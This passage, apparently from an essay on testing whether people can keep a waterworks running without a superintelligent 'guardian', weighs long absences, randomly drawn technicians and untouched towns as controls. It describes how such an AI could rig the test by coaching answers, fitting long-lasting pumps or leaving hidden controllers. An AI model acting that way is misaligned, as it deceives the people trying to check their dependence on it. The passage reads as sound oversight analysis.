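During a long absence, the superintelligence's earlier influence on the test can wear off. Coached answers go out of date, and judges may change their views. New pumps would outlast most tests, so inspectors might have to fit worn ones beforehand, much as they could lock away the spare seals. An AI system left behind might not become less effective, and could improve with practice.

An even longer absence would let a new generation of technicians replace the old one. If technicians work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, a quarter of those the guardian chose will have retired after 10 years, and all of them after 40. Their replacements would still learn from people the guardian taught and perhaps from its books. If they could do the job well, that would show that people can pass on the necessary skills by themselves, which no shorter test can show. But the country would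 have to go without its guardian for 40 years to find out, which is too long to count as a test.

Communities that the guardian has never served could supply judges and a standard of comparison as well as scenarios. They would be an imperfect control group, because people who choose to live without a guardian may be unusually self-reliant, and the guardian may have influenced who made that choice. These communities would also benefit from trade with towns that used it.

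Towns where the guardian has never worked might be most useful as places to hold the test. Inspectors could choose ten technicians by a physical draw from the whole staff of our waterworks and send them to run such a town's water supply. The draw would rule out a hand-picked shift, and the technicians would find no new pumps, hidden controllers or familiar faults in the town. The score would have to allow for the time they needed to learn the local equipment. The town's own crew would also have to be ready to take over if the visitors made a dangerous mistake, so the visitors would again have someone standing by to rescue them.
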